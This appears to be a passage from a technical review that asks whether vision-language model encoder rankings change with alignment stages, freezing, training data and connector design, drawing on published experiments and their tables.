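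A correlation over a handful of encoders is even less reliable. Ding and colleagues measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which an encoder's features vary substantially. Across the five models with a single encoder, it correlated at 0.89 with the benchmark score. Without SAM, which is low on both, the correlation falls to about 0.52. CLIP had the highest effective rank, 54.8 compared with 54.0 for ConvNeXt, but scored 7 points lower than ConvNeXt. Using this measure would not have avoided any training, because the team computed it on models that were already trained.

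### What the predictors are checked against

RAVEL produces a score without training, but the evidence that the score is valid comes entirely from trained models. Yang and colleagues trained them all with the same LLaVA-style recipe and treated the resulting averages as the ground truth, so any bias in that recipe also affects the standard they use to judge the predictor. For example, the ground truth includes the suspiciously low score of SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 with Qwen3-1.7B, so a predictor that ranked this encoder among the best would have lost accuracy.

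The RAVEL score also depends only on the encoder and the language backbone. When SigLIP and CLIP are paired with Vicuna, each encoder's score would not change with the training recipe, so the scores could not predict the reversal that Gröger and colleagues saw when they dropped the alignment stage. The same applies to any other measure computed only from the pretrained parts.

RAVEL is thus best understood as a low-compute estimate of the fixed-recipe effect under a LLaVA-style recipe. That is enough to reduce 70 candidates to a shortlist, particularly for a developer who plans to use a similar recipe. It is unknown whether RAVEL also predicts the best-recipe effect. Testing this would require tuning the recipe separately for many encoders and comparing their best scores with the predictions.

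## Do training stages, freezing and data change which encoder wins?

A ranking of encoders, whether it comes from trained models or from a predictor such as RAVEL, applies to the training recipe it was based on. Developers who use a different recipe can rely on the ranking only if the encoders keep the same order under that recipe. Many studies have tested recipe choices, but most compared them by score, and a recipe can raise every score without changing the order of the encoders.

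Suppose encoder B leads encoder A by L points, and a change of recipe adds g_B points to B's score and g_A to A's. B's new lead is

L + (g_B − g_A)

The term in brackets is the interaction. If both encoders gain 5 points, the interaction is zero and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking changes only if A's gain exceeds B's by more than L. Measuring the interaction takes at least four trained models, one for each combination of encoder and recipe.

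### Leaving out the alignment stage

Karamcheti and colleagues tested the alignment stage on their reproduction of LLaVA v1.5, which uses CLIP. Leaving the stage out improved the aggregate score (p = 0.00558) and cut training cost by 20 to 25%. They therefore omitted it from their encoder comparison, although they had tested the omission only with CLIP. If DINOv2 depends on an alignment stage more than CLIP does, the comparison made DINOv2 look worse than it would under the usual two stages.

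*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* includes the runs needed to measure the interaction for another pair of encoders, CLIP and the larger DFN-CLIP. The researchers kept LLaVA-1.5's default settings and trained both encoders with several language backbones, with and without an alignment stage. That stage used either LLaVA's web captions or PixMo's detailed captions by human annotators.

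The general score averages three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMMU, MMBench and MMStar). The fine-grained score measures recognition of flowers, pets, dishes and ImageNet categories. Each fine-grained question offers the right name and the four wrong names that another CLIP model scored as most similar to the image. The last two columns of the table show DFN-CLIP's lead over CLIP.

| Language backbone | Alignment captions | General: CLIP | General: DFN-CLIP | Lead, general | Lead, fine-grained |
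|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 39.3 | 38.2 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 41.3 | 40.0 | −1.3 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 48.6 | 46.0 | −2.6 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | None | 48.4 | 43.4 | −5.0 | +2.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA | 41.2 | 41.4 | +0.2 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | LLaVA | 48.3 | 49.5 | +1.2 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | LLaVA | 49.9 | 50.9 | +1.0 | +7.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | PixMo | 41.6 | 43.4 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
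| Qwen2-7B | PixMo | 47.6 | 49.4 | +1.8 | +6.1 |

On general questions, CLIP wins all four comparisons without an alignment stage, and DFN-CLIP wins all five with one. Some of the leads are too small to count individually. Three models in the study, including the released LLaVA-1.5, combine CLIP, Vicuna and LLaVA's data, yet their general scores range from 41.2 to 41.8. But if each comparison were a coin toss, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of one encoder winning every comparison without the stage and the other winning every comparison with it.

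With Qwen2-7B, LLaVA's captions raised DFN-CLIP's general score by 3.5 points and lowered CLIP's by 0.3. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, they raised DFN-CLIP's score by 7.5 points and CLIP's by 1.5. A summary table in the same work lists the PixMo score of 49.4 as CLIP's, which would put CLIP ahead in that row. The average leads reported in the text are correct only if 49.4 is DFN-CLIP's score, so the table is probably mislabelled.

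DFN-CLIP leads in every row on fine-grained recognition, so the reversal does not extend to those tasks. A developer who wants a model to identify plants would choose DFN-CLIP under either recipe, but for general questions the choice depends on whether training includes an alignment stage. The source of the captions matters less, since switching from LLaVA's captions to PixMo changes the size of DFN-CLIP's lead but never reverses it.

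Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern, with SigLIP narrowly beating CLIP when there was an alignment stage and clearly losing when there wasn't. In both cases, skipping the stage favoured CLIP. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they give reason to doubt that a test on CLIP alone can justify dropping the stage for every encoder.

They also cast doubt on Prismatic's result for CLIP itself. With CLIP and Vicuna, the alignment stage raised the general score by 1.9 points and the fine-grained score by 5.1, and Gröger and colleagues found a gain of 3.1 points with the same two components. Karamcheti and colleagues found the opposite in Prismatic, with essentially the same data and components. The disagreement could be due to chance or to Prismatic's different benchmarks, which include four on locating objects.

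### How much alignment data each kind of encoder needs

*Cambrian-1* tested the alignment stage most broadly, using 23 encoders. It connected each encoder to Vicuna-1.5-7B and trained the connector on zero, 0.5 million or 1.2 million alignment examples. It then instruction-tuned every model on 737,000 examples with the same hyperparameters. Models with an alignment stage did better overall, and more alignment data helped further.

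All kinds of encoder improved on general questions and visual perception. On text and chart benchmarks, only encoders trained with language, such as CLIP and SigLIP, benefited, which widened their existing lead. Their scores ranged from about 20 to 50, while encoders trained on images alone stayed at roughly 18 or 19 points under every recipe.

Results on knowledge benchmarks were mixed, probably because these benchmarks hardly depend on vision. Removing the images lowered the average score on four of them (ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D) by less than 5 points, so a better encoder or a better-trained connector cannot change these scores much. Averaging them with other benchmarks makes the encoders look more alike and hides part of any interaction between encoder and training setup.

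The team's charts summarise each kind of encoder as a distribution. They support the conclusion that an alignment stage is generally worthwhile, but readers can't tell from them whether two encoders of the same kind, such as CLIP and SigLIP, switched ranks.

### Aligning each encoder separately

An alignment stage can also treat encoders individually. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EAGLE*, the work that introduced the Eagle models, paired CLIP with one of four other encoders and tried a procedure they call pre-alignment:

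1. Train each encoder with its own connector on the instruction data, keeping the language backbone frozen.
2. Combine the encoders and train a shared connector on image-caption pairs.
3. Train the whole model on the instruction data.

The usual procedure omits the first step. The table gives the average over six benchmarks, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Encoder paired with CLIP | Encoders frozen | Encoders trained | Pre-aligned, then trained |
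|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 62.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Pix2Struct | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| SAM | 59.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 |
| EVA-02 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 65.3 |

Pre-alignment added 1.4 points for EVA-02, moving it from last place to second, but added nothing for ConvNeXt. This fits Shi and colleagues' reason for using the method. They suspected that encoders trained only on vision tasks produce features poorly suited to a language model, and ConvNeXt had already been trained on captions.

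EVA-02's second place is not secure, since it leads Pix2Struct by only 0.1 points and SAM by 0.4. The disappearance of Pix2Struct's 1.2-point lead over EVA-02 is a clearer result. ConvNeXt remained the best partner for CLIP under all three recipes, so a developer adding just one encoder would have chosen it each time.

Pre-alignment also gives each encoder an extra round of training on the instruction data. EVA-02's gain may therefore come partly from this extra training rather than from aligning the encoders one at a time. Giving the ordinary recipe the same extra training would separate the two explanations.

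### Training the encoder or keeping it frozen

Karamcheti and colleagues also tried training the encoder, both with and without an alignment stage. Performance fell on almost every benchmark (p = 0.00381), most sharply on tasks that require locating objects. As with the alignment stage, they tested this on their baseline model, so the result does not show whether training the encoders would change their ranking.

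*Cambrian-1* found the opposite. Training the encoder improved scores in every benchmark category except knowledge, where they barely changed. Encoders trained with language always benefited, while those trained on images alone gained most on visual perception. The paper's main ranking still compares frozen encoders, the setup that did worse in its own tests, because training some of the largest encoders took too much computing power.

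Shi and colleagues report both conditions for individual encoders, so their results are more useful for checking the order of the encoders. They used Vicuna-7B, about 595,000 caption pairs and 934,000 instruction examples. The OCRBench columns in the table show the number of correct answers to its 1,000 questions about reading text. The last two columns average all seven benchmarks in the comparison, each converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

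| Encoder | GQA, frozen | GQA, trained | OCRBench, frozen | OCRBench, trained | Average, frozen | Average, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 63.7 | 63.7 | 402 | 527 | 62.6 | 65.2 |
| EVA-02 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 58 | 387 | 54.8 | 61.9 |
| Pix2Struct | 52.5 | 54.1 | 443 | 425 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| DINOv2 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 39 | 37 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| SAM | 54.9 | 60.1 | 32 | 38 | 50.2 | 52.6 |

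Every encoder's average rises with training, but by very different amounts. EVA-02 starts 1.9 points behind Pix2Struct, gains about 7 points more than it does, and finishes 5.0 ahead. Almost all of EVA-02's gain comes from OCRBench and TextVQA, the two benchmarks that require reading. EVA-02 was originally trained for object detection, and it apparently learned to read much better once its weights were trained on the instruction data. The same training barely helped DINOv2 and SAM, which still answered fewer than 40 of the 1,000 OCRBench questions correctly.

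The leaders on individual benchmarks also change. On OCRBench, Pix2Struct is ahead by 41 answers when the encoders are frozen, and ConvNeXt is ahead by 102 when they are trained. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of such a difference is about 22 answers, which makes Pix2Struct's lead somewhat doubtful but not ConvNeXt's. On GQA, ConvNeXt drops from first to third when the encoders are trained, but the top three are then within 1.2 points of each other, and each result appears to come from a single run. DINOv2's gain relative to ConvNeXt is more convincing, since it was 2.9 points behind when frozen and essentially level when trained.

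ConvNeXt has the highest overall average under both recipes. Freezing matters much more when choosing between the middle-ranked encoders or picking one for a particular task.

EVA-02 scored 61.9 after training on 934,000 further examples had modified it, so the frozen score is a better measure of the encoder as its developers released it.

### Why training the encoder helped some teams and hurt another

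Image size explains part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues tested CLIP at 336 pixels, the size used in its own pretraining, and at 448 pixels. At 336 pixels, training the encoder raised the average over six benchmarks only from 61.5 to 61.7. At 448 pixels, it raised the average from 59.8 to 64.5. About three quarters of that gain came from OCRBench, where correct answers rose from 285 to 496.

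CLIP has a learned position vector for each square in its 24-by-24 grid. An image 448 pixels wide makes a 32-by-32 grid, so the software interpolates between the learned vectors. A frozen encoder cannot adapt to these new positions, and frozen CLIP did worse with the larger images than with the smaller ones. Karamcheti and colleagues used 336-pixel images, and at that size Shi and colleagues gained almost nothing from training the encoder.

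This accounts for the lack of a gain in Prismatic but not for the loss. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the loss. Prismatic's heaviest losses were on questions answered with box coordinates, and neither Shi and colleagues nor *Cambrian-1* used benchmarks of this kind. Training an encoder to help produce text could damage its information about exact positions while improving its ability to read.

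Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that their training data may have lacked scale or diversity. Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since they used 665,000 instruction examples and the *Cambrian-1* team used 737,000. The kinds of examples may matter more. Shi and colleagues added several sets of documents and charts to LLaVA's data. The encoder's learning rate may also be a cause, since it mattered so much in the dispute over encoder-free models. Apart from the test of image size, none of these studies varied the suspected causes one at a time.

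The gain from unfreezing the encoder can be much larger with more training. Google's *EmbeddingGemma 2* compares a frozen and a trained encoder in a model that turns text, images and sound into vectors for search. Training the encoder raised the average score from 48.2 to 52.3. Scores rose by 5.8 points on images, 4.0 on video and 1.7 on visual documents. The final model trains on about two trillion tokens in this stage, but the comparison used an earlier version of the recipe.

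This model does not generate answers, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the other studies. The result supports training the encoder when data are plentiful, but the test included only one vision encoder, so it provides no evidence about whether a different one would have gained more.

### A ranking that freezing reversed

Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024), in *What matters when building vision-language models?*, found a clear reversal in which of two ways of feeding image features to a language backbone works better. The first is the design described at the start, where visual tokens join the text in one input sequence. In the second, called cross-attention, new layers inserted between those of the language backbone give the text positions access to the image features.

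The team joined the SigLIP encoder to Mistral-7B in both designs and trained each for 6,000 steps on the same amount of data. In one pair of runs, both pretrained models stayed frozen. In the other pair, the team adapted them with LoRA, a method that leaves each pretrained weight matrix W in place and adds a trainable correction:

W + BA

B has few columns and A has few rows, so the correction contains far fewer numbers than W. The scores are averages over VQAv2, TextVQA, image captioning and a benchmark of questions that require outside knowledge. Each question came with four worked examples.

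| Pretrained models | Visual tokens in the sequence | Cross-attention | Lead of cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 60.3 | 66.7 | +6.4 |
| Adapted with LoRA | 69.5 | 67.3 | −2.2 |

LoRA added 9.2 points to the design with visual tokens in the sequence and only 0.6 to cross-attention. The paper's text reports a frozen lead of 7 points and a LoRA gain of 12.9, which do not match the scores in its table, but the ranking reverses with either set of figures. The 8.6-point difference between the two gains in the table is much larger than most leads between good encoders.

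The likely reason is that cross-attention's new layers have well over a billion more trainable parameters than the other design's, which gives it more ways to adapt to visual input when the pretrained models are frozen. LoRA gives the other design a similar opportunity. Laurençon and colleagues ran the LoRA comparison to test their suspicion that too few trainable parameters were limiting the frozen models.

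They first tried training all the weights, but the loss diverged in the design with visual tokens in the sequence, even at much lower learning rates. They suggest that using LoRA instead of full training may explain why adapting the encoder helped them but not Karamcheti and colleagues. LoRA cannot be essential, because Shi and colleagues trained the whole model and still saw gains. The LoRA runs changed both the language backbone and the encoder, so they do not show which change produced the improvement.

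This comparison did not vary the encoder, so it is only indirect evidence about how encoders rank. It does show that relying on a frozen test can lead a developer to choose the wrong component for a model that will later be trained. The frozen result still applies to a developer who cannot change the language backbone. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) notes that the experiment did not measure text-only performance, which usually drops unless training on images also includes ordinary text. The LoRA scores may therefore omit a loss in text-only performance that matters to such a developer.

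### Training the language backbone during alignment

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* also tests an alignment stage in which the connector trains alone for the first 20% of the steps and together with the language backbone for the remaining 80%. The stage raised fine-grained recognition scores by an average of 5.5 points, from 68.0 to 73.4 with LLaVA's captions and from 66.6 to 72.3 with PixMo's. General scores rose by 0.4 points with LLaVA's captions and did not change with PixMo's.

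LLaVA's captions still gave a slightly higher score than PixMo's after the backbone was unfrozen. The results therefore do not support the possibility, which the researchers had considered, that a frozen backbone prevents a model from benefiting from PixMo's better captions.

All these runs used DFN-CLIP and Qwen2-7B. They show that the change suits this combination, but not how it would affect DFN-CLIP's lead over CLIP if both encoders received it. A test of instruction data has the same limitation because it used only one encoder. In that test, tuning the base version of Qwen2-VL on LLaVA's examples instead of its developers' own two million lowered fine-grained recognition by 2.4 points and general scores by 1.3.

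### More instruction data for DINOv2 and CLIP

More data might help a weaker encoder catch up, because the language backbone has more examples from which to learn to use the encoder's features. *Cambrian-1* tested this with CLIP and DINOv2 encoders that had the same network size, patch size and 336-pixel input. It trained a model with each encoder on 737,000 and on 5 million instruction examples, both with the encoder frozen and with it unfrozen.

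The gap between the two encoders shrank with 5 million examples, particularly on knowledge and visual perception, but CLIP remained ahead when both had the larger dataset. The team describes the narrowing in words and a chart but doesn't give a number for it.

On several benchmarks, DINOv2 with a trained encoder and 5 million instruction examples beat the CLIP model with 737,000, but it had almost seven times as much data. This result suggests that more data can help as much as a better encoder. It does not show that DINOv2 is the better encoder when both use the same recipe.

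Training the encoder and adding data did not fix DINOv2's main weakness, reading text. *Cambrian-1* suggests that the training images may also be a cause, because DINOv2's 142 million images contain much less writing than CLIP's.

### Different images for the encoder itself

To test this suspicion, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained both kinds of encoder on the same two billion web images. They trained CLIP on the images and their captions, and the other encoders, called Web-DINO, on the images alone using DINOv2's method. The encoders have 1 to 7 billion parameters, far more than those in the similar comparison by Liu and colleagues.

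This experiment changes the encoder, not the recipe for connecting it, because the effects of an encoder's training images are already built into the model a developer downloads. The results therefore help explain why one encoder beats another, but they do not show that a different connector recipe would change the ranking.

Fan and colleagues evaluated the encoders using the two-stage procedure from *Cambrian-1*, with Llama-3 8B as the language backbone and the encoder frozen. Every encoder supplied 576 visual tokens, and they averaged the results over 16 benchmarks.

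Whether Web-DINO's or CLIP's training method scores higher depends on the model size at which researchers compare them. Web-DINO's average rose with size, from 49.0 at 1 billion parameters to 50.8 at 2 billion, 51.7 at 3 billion, 52.8 at 5 billion and 53.9 at 7 billion, while CLIP largely stopped improving after 3 billion. CLIP led by 2.2 points at 2 billion parameters, but Web-DINO was ahead from 5 billion upwards.

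CLIP's lack of progress may be partly due to its hyperparameters. At every model size, Fan and colleagues used the hyperparameters published for each method's largest existing model, but larger CLIP encoders might need different ones. The team did adjust the settings of a third method, the masked autoencoder, because its training became unstable as the models grew. A separate hyperparameter search for CLIP would show whether the method itself stops improving or does so only with these settings.

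The team then used a small vision-language model to filter the images. They made one set of images with any readable text (50.3% of the collection) and another of only those with charts, tables or documents (1.3%). They trained new encoders with 2 billion parameters on each set.

| Encoder | Training images | General | Text and charts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 72.2 | 36.1 | 53.0 |
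| Web-DINO | All | 72.8 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Web-DINO | With readable text | 73.0 | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| Web-DINO | Charts, tables and documents | 70.7 | 40.4 | 53.7 |

Training on the narrowest selection of images raised Web-DINO's score on text and charts by 13.6 points, enough to beat CLIP by 4.3, but lowered its score on general questions by 2.1. Every encoder in the table was trained on 2 billion examples, counting repeats, so this one went through its roughly 26 million images about 77 times. The improvement came from the content of the images, not from a larger number of them.

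The reversal compares an encoder trained on the filtered images with CLIP, which was not trained on them and might improve just as much if it were. Language also had an indirect role, because a model trained on text selected the images. Still, the experiment shows that an encoder can learn to support reading without any captions, which is evidence against the idea that DINOv2 does poorly on reading tasks simply because its training method does not use language.

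The gap between encoders also depends on image size. At 224 pixels, the largest Web-DINO, trained on 8 billion examples, averaged 55.2 and SigLIP averaged 55.4. At about 380 pixels, they averaged 57.4 and 60.0, so SigLIP's lead grew from 0.2 points to 2.6. Web-DINO needed 518-pixel images to reach 59.9.

All these scores also come from models trained with the same connector recipe. The alignment-stage learning rate was 0.00001, a hundredth of the LLaVA-1.5 rate, and Fan and colleagues report no test of other rates. They used a single language backbone and expect similar results with others, but did not check. The size at which Web-DINO overtakes CLIP could therefore shift under another recipe.

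### Which choices changed the order

The table separates tests that could detect a change in the ranking from those that used only one encoder.

| Recipe choice | Study | Did the order change? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the alignment stage | Karamcheti and colleagues | Not tested; only CLIP |
| Dropping the alignment stage | Gröger and colleagues | Yes, CLIP overtook SigLIP |
| Dropping the alignment stage | *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* | Yes on general questions, where CLIP overtook DFN-CLIP; no on fine-grained recognition |
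| Using better alignment captions | *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* | No |
| Adding alignment data | *Cambrian-1* | Unclear for individual encoders; the gap between kinds of encoder widened on text and charts |
| Pre-aligning each encoder | Shi and colleagues | Yes below first place, by very small margins |
| Training the language backbone during alignment | *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* | Not tested; only DFN-CLIP |
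| Training the encoder | Karamcheti and colleagues | Not tested; only the baseline encoder |
| Training the encoder | Shi and colleagues | Yes, EVA-02 overtook Pix2Struct; ConvNeXt stayed first on average |
| Training the encoder | *EmbeddingGemma 2* | Not tested; only one vision encoder |
| Adapting both pretrained models with LoRA | Laurençon and colleagues | Yes, between two fusion designs; encoders not compared |
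| Adding instruction data | *Cambrian-1* | No, CLIP's lead over DINOv2 shrank |
| Changing the encoder's size or training images | Fan and colleagues | Yes, Web-DINO overtook CLIP, but this changes the encoder itself |

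## Does the connector's design change which encoder wins?

Researchers usually use one connector design, often a two-layer MLP, for every encoder they compare. This is fair if another design would shift all the scores by about the same amount. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla provide a good test of that assumption because they paired nine individual encoders, and some combinations of them, with both a two-layer and a three-layer MLP.

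### A matched comparison of encoder architectures

Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla mainly asked whether a vision-language model needs a vision transformer as its encoder. A vision transformer lets every patch of an image exchange information directly with every other patch, while a state-space model scans the grid of patches and updates a running summary. VMamba, the main state-space encoder in the study, scans in four directions. They argue that this builds the image's layout into the network, whereas a vision transformer relies on position vectors whose influence may fade in later layers.

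The main comparison used encoders trained only to classify photographs from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories. Each encoder received 224-pixel images and supplied 196 visual tokens to Vicuna-7B through a two-layer MLP. The encoder stayed frozen during a single pass through 665,000 instruction examples. All runs used the same seed, batch order and learning rate.

The table shows some of the results. MaxViT combines convolution with attention, and MambaVision combines state-space layers with attention. The localization score is the average over four benchmarks in which the model must give the position of a described object.

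| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Questions | Localization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 | 57.25 | 17.82 | 51.95 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 57.17 | 13.92 | 51.36 |
| MaxViT-T | 31 | 58.75 | 15.79 | 52.98 |
| MaxViT-L | 212 | 57.30 | 10.81 | 51.05 |
| MambaVision-L | 228 | 56.94 | 31.51 | 53.52 |
| VMamba-T | 30 | 62.07 | 39.20 | 59.00 |
| VMamba-S | 50 | 62.39 | 39.17 | 59.27 |
| VMamba-B | 80 | 61.38 | 27.89 | 56.88 |

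VMamba-T scores 7.05 points higher overall than ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, and 21.38 points higher on localization. Larger encoders often do worse. MaxViT-L is more accurate than ViT-S on ImageNet classification (84.9% vs. 78.8%) but scores 7 points lower on localization. The researchers suspect that large classifiers keep the information needed to name the main object and discard most of the spatial detail.

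Matching the number of visual tokens across encoders put MambaVision at a disadvantage. MaxViT, MambaVision and VMamba process images in four stages, and the researchers took features from the third because it yields 196 tokens. All six versions of MambaVision scored higher overall with features from the fourth stage, by 0.3 to 3.6 points, although that stage yields only 49 tokens. Even with fourth-stage features, the best version scored only 54.33, so the choice of stage does not explain VMamba's lead.

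VMamba's lead also depends on the training data. A ViT-B trained on the larger ImageNet-21K scored 61.04 overall, above every VMamba in the table, and CLIP scored 68.38 at the same image size. The matched comparison therefore applies to architectures trained on the same limited data, and a developer choosing among released encoders would still prefer CLIP.

### Adding a third layer

Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla then tried encoders with further training in object detection, which should help with localization. ViTDet, a vision transformer adapted to that task, has B, L and H versions with 111, 331 and 662 million parameters. Each version turns a 1024-pixel square image into 4,096 visual tokens. ViTDet-B did well, but ViTDet-L scored lower on localization than ViT-S had without detection training. The researchers call such failures localization collapse. They replaced the two-layer connector with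 a three-layer one, kept the other settings and trained again.

| Localization score | Two layers | Three layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTDet-B | 43.74 | 28.26 | −15.48 |
| ViTDet-L | 13.05 | 44.58 | +31.53 |
| ViTDet-H | 35.38 | 47.40 | +12.02 |

The scores for ViTDet-L and ViTDet-H form a two-by-two experiment:

- With two layers, H leads L by 35.38 − 13.05 = 22.33 points.
- With three layers, H leads L by 47.40 − 44.58 = 2.82 points.
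- The interaction is 2.82 − 22.33 = −19.51 points.

Subtracting L's gain from H's gives the same interaction, 12.02 − 31.53 = −19.51. H wins with both connectors, but its lead shrinks by about seven eighths. A developer deciding whether to use an encoder twice as large might well choose H after the first comparison and L after the second.

When ViTDet-B is included, the winner depends on the connector. The order is B, H, L with two layers and H, L, B with three. B leads L by 30.69 points with two layers but trails it by 16.32 with three. The order changes in the same way for the average score on questions, where B, H and L score 63.00, 61.89 and 57.64 with the two-layer connector and 60.89, 64.05 and 63.55 with the three-layer one.

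The paper's main text recommends the third layer as a way to stabilise training, but only an appendix reports that ViTDet-B's localization score fell by 15 points with it. The researchers had planned to include encoders that already worked well, to check that the third layer did them no harm, and ViTDet-B is such an encoder. Each score comes from one seed, so an unlucky run might explain the drop. If so, bad luck might also explain part of ViTDet-L's low score with two layers.

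The third layer also greatly improved some combinations of encoders. At 384 pixels, SigLIP alone scored 72.44 overall with the two-layer connector. Adding DINOv2 lowered the score by 13.75 points, to 58.69, with two layers, but the combination scored 74.22 with three. Its 1.78-point lead over SigLIP's two-layer score is not a fair comparison, because the researchers did not run SigLIP alone with three layers. A modest gain for SigLIP from the third layer would erase that lead.

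When they combined DINOv2 with CLIP at 336 pixels, the third layer raised localization from 13.92 to 59.40. The score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, rose only from 12.93 to 15.22, compared with 45.78 for CLIP alone. Karamcheti and colleagues found the same weakness in reading when they combined these two encoders.

### When a larger connector does not help

The VMamba versions trained for detection received rectangular images of 1333 by 800 pixels and produced 4,150 visual tokens. VMamba-T and VMamba-B collapsed with the two-layer connector, and the researchers tried both a third layer and square images of 512 pixels.

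| Localization score | Rectangular, two layers | Rectangular, three layers | Square, two layers | Square, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 14.86 | 37.93 | 44.52 | 46.75 |
| VMamba-S | 47.94 | 47.06 | 47.60 | 47.38 |
| VMamba-B | 15.02 | 16.23 | 45.63 | 46.90 |

The third layer helped VMamba-T a great deal but raised VMamba-B's score by only 1.21 points. Square images raised VMamba-B's score by 30.61 points with the original connector and reduced the gap between the best and worst of the three encoders from 33.08 points to 3.08. VMamba-S, which had never collapsed, hardly changed in any condition.

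Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla attribute the recovery to the square shape, but the smaller images also cut the number of visual tokens to about a quarter. ViTDet-L collapsed with square images, so a rectangular shape cannot be the only cause of collapse. Testing square images about 1,030 pixels wide, which would have roughly the same area as the rectangular ones, would separate the effect of shape from that of size.

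### Lost in the connector or unused by the language backbone?

The researchers consider two explanations for the collapses. Either the encoder's features contain object positions but the connector is too limited to pass them on, or the connector passes them on and the language backbone fails to use them. They treat the third layer as a test of the first explanation and square images as a test of the second.

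ViTDet-L was frozen and received the same images in both runs, so its features must have contained much of the spatial information that the model without the third layer did not use. Because the language backbone was training at the same time as the connector, the result does not show whether the third layer preserved more of that information or only presented it in a form that was easier to learn from.

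The test with square images is even harder to interpret, because changing the image changes the encoder's features, the connector's input and the length of the backbone's input sequence. Any of these could have caused the recovery.

Poor training is a third possibility, and the result from combining DINOv2 and CLIP supports it. CLIP alone scored 55.10 on localization through a two-layer connector, while the combination scored 13.92. If both encoders' features are joined within each visual token, as in the Prismatic code the researchers used, the two-layer connector could have ignored DINOv2 and matched CLIP alone, so its size does not explain the low score.

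The recipe may have made such failures more likely, because it has no alignment stage and trains the connector from random weights at a learning rate of 0.00002, a fiftieth of the rate in LLaVA-1.5's alignment stage. The researchers kept both choices fixed, so an alignment stage or a higher learning rate might have prevented some of the collapses without a third layer.

A more direct test would train a small network to predict object positions from the connector's output in a collapsed model. If the network succeeded, the information must have reached the language backbone. If it failed there but succeeded on the encoder's features, the connector would be the likely cause. Training each combination with several seeds would also show whether a collapse is typical of that combination or specific to one run.

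### Measuring what a connector loses

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared image features before and after the connector in three finished models. LLaVA's MLP turns each feature vector into one visual token. Idefics2's resampler uses attention to condense 576 feature vectors into 64 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring vectors into one token, which gives 144 tokens.

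One of their measures compares neighbour lists as RAVEL does, but takes one list of similar images from the encoder's features and the other from the connector's output. With 100 neighbours, the highest overlap for LLaVA was 61.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL kept only about a tenth of its neighbours. However, a low overlap does not prove that information has been lost. Suppose image A lies at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2), so that B is closer to A than C is. If a connector triples the first coordinate, B moves to (3, 0) and C becomes the closer one, but dividing that coordinate by three would recover the original positions.

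Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether the features were still useful for finding photographs of the same bird species. The table shows how often the five most similar photographs included at least one of that species.

| Model | Before the connector (%) | After the connector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.82 | 17.22 |
| Idefics2 | 30.81 | 25.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.74 | 26.44 |

Qwen2.5-VL moves from last place to first, although its final lead over Idefics2 is small. The team suspects that it rises because its encoder was trained together with the rest of the model. Judging this encoder by its features alone would greatly underestimate what the language backbone receives. But the three models differ in encoder, connector, backbone and training, so the reversal cannot be attributed to connector design alone.

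Li and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's features from the connector's output. On COCO photographs, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. These errors are not directly comparable, because the team used a small MLP for LLaVA and a large transformer for the other two models. Switching LLaVA to a transformer raised its error on one dataset almost fivefold, from 0.050 to 0.237. The team acknowledges that it cannot tell whether the connector or the reconstruction network is responsible for the error.

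Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Images with larger errors tended to receive worse captions, with rank correlations of −0.21 for Idefics2 and −0.08 for LLaVA on COCO, but Qwen2.5-VL showed no such relationship. In LLaVA, larger errors in the part of an image that contained the answer were also associated with lower accuracy. The measure is evidently related to performance, but it explains little of the variation between images.

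### Tests of connector types

Several other studies have found that the type of connector matters little, or that one type is better by a moderate amount. The best-known is by McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *MM1*. They connected a CLIP-style encoder to a language backbone with 1.2 billion parameters through three kinds of connector:

- Average pooling, which takes the mean of neighbouring features before a linear layer.
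- Attention pooling, in which trained query vectors collect information from the whole image.
- C-Abstractor, which uses convolution to combine features while preserving local detail.

McKinzie and colleagues tried each of the three connector types with 64 and 144 visual tokens and with images of 224 and 336 pixels. More tokens and larger images improved the scores, but no connector type was consistently better. After instruction tuning, all three performed very similarly with 336-pixel images and 144 tokens. They say this contradicts the findings of earlier work on Honeybee, the model that introduced C-Abstractor. They still chose C-Abstractor for their final model.

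McKinzie and colleagues' result does not contradict the reversal among the ViTDet encoders. They compared connectors using one encoder and compared encoders in a separate experiment, which can show that connector type matters little for that encoder, but not whether it would matter for another. Their instruction tuning also trained the encoder and language backbone, either of which might have adapted to a weaker connector. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, by contrast, kept the encoder frozen.

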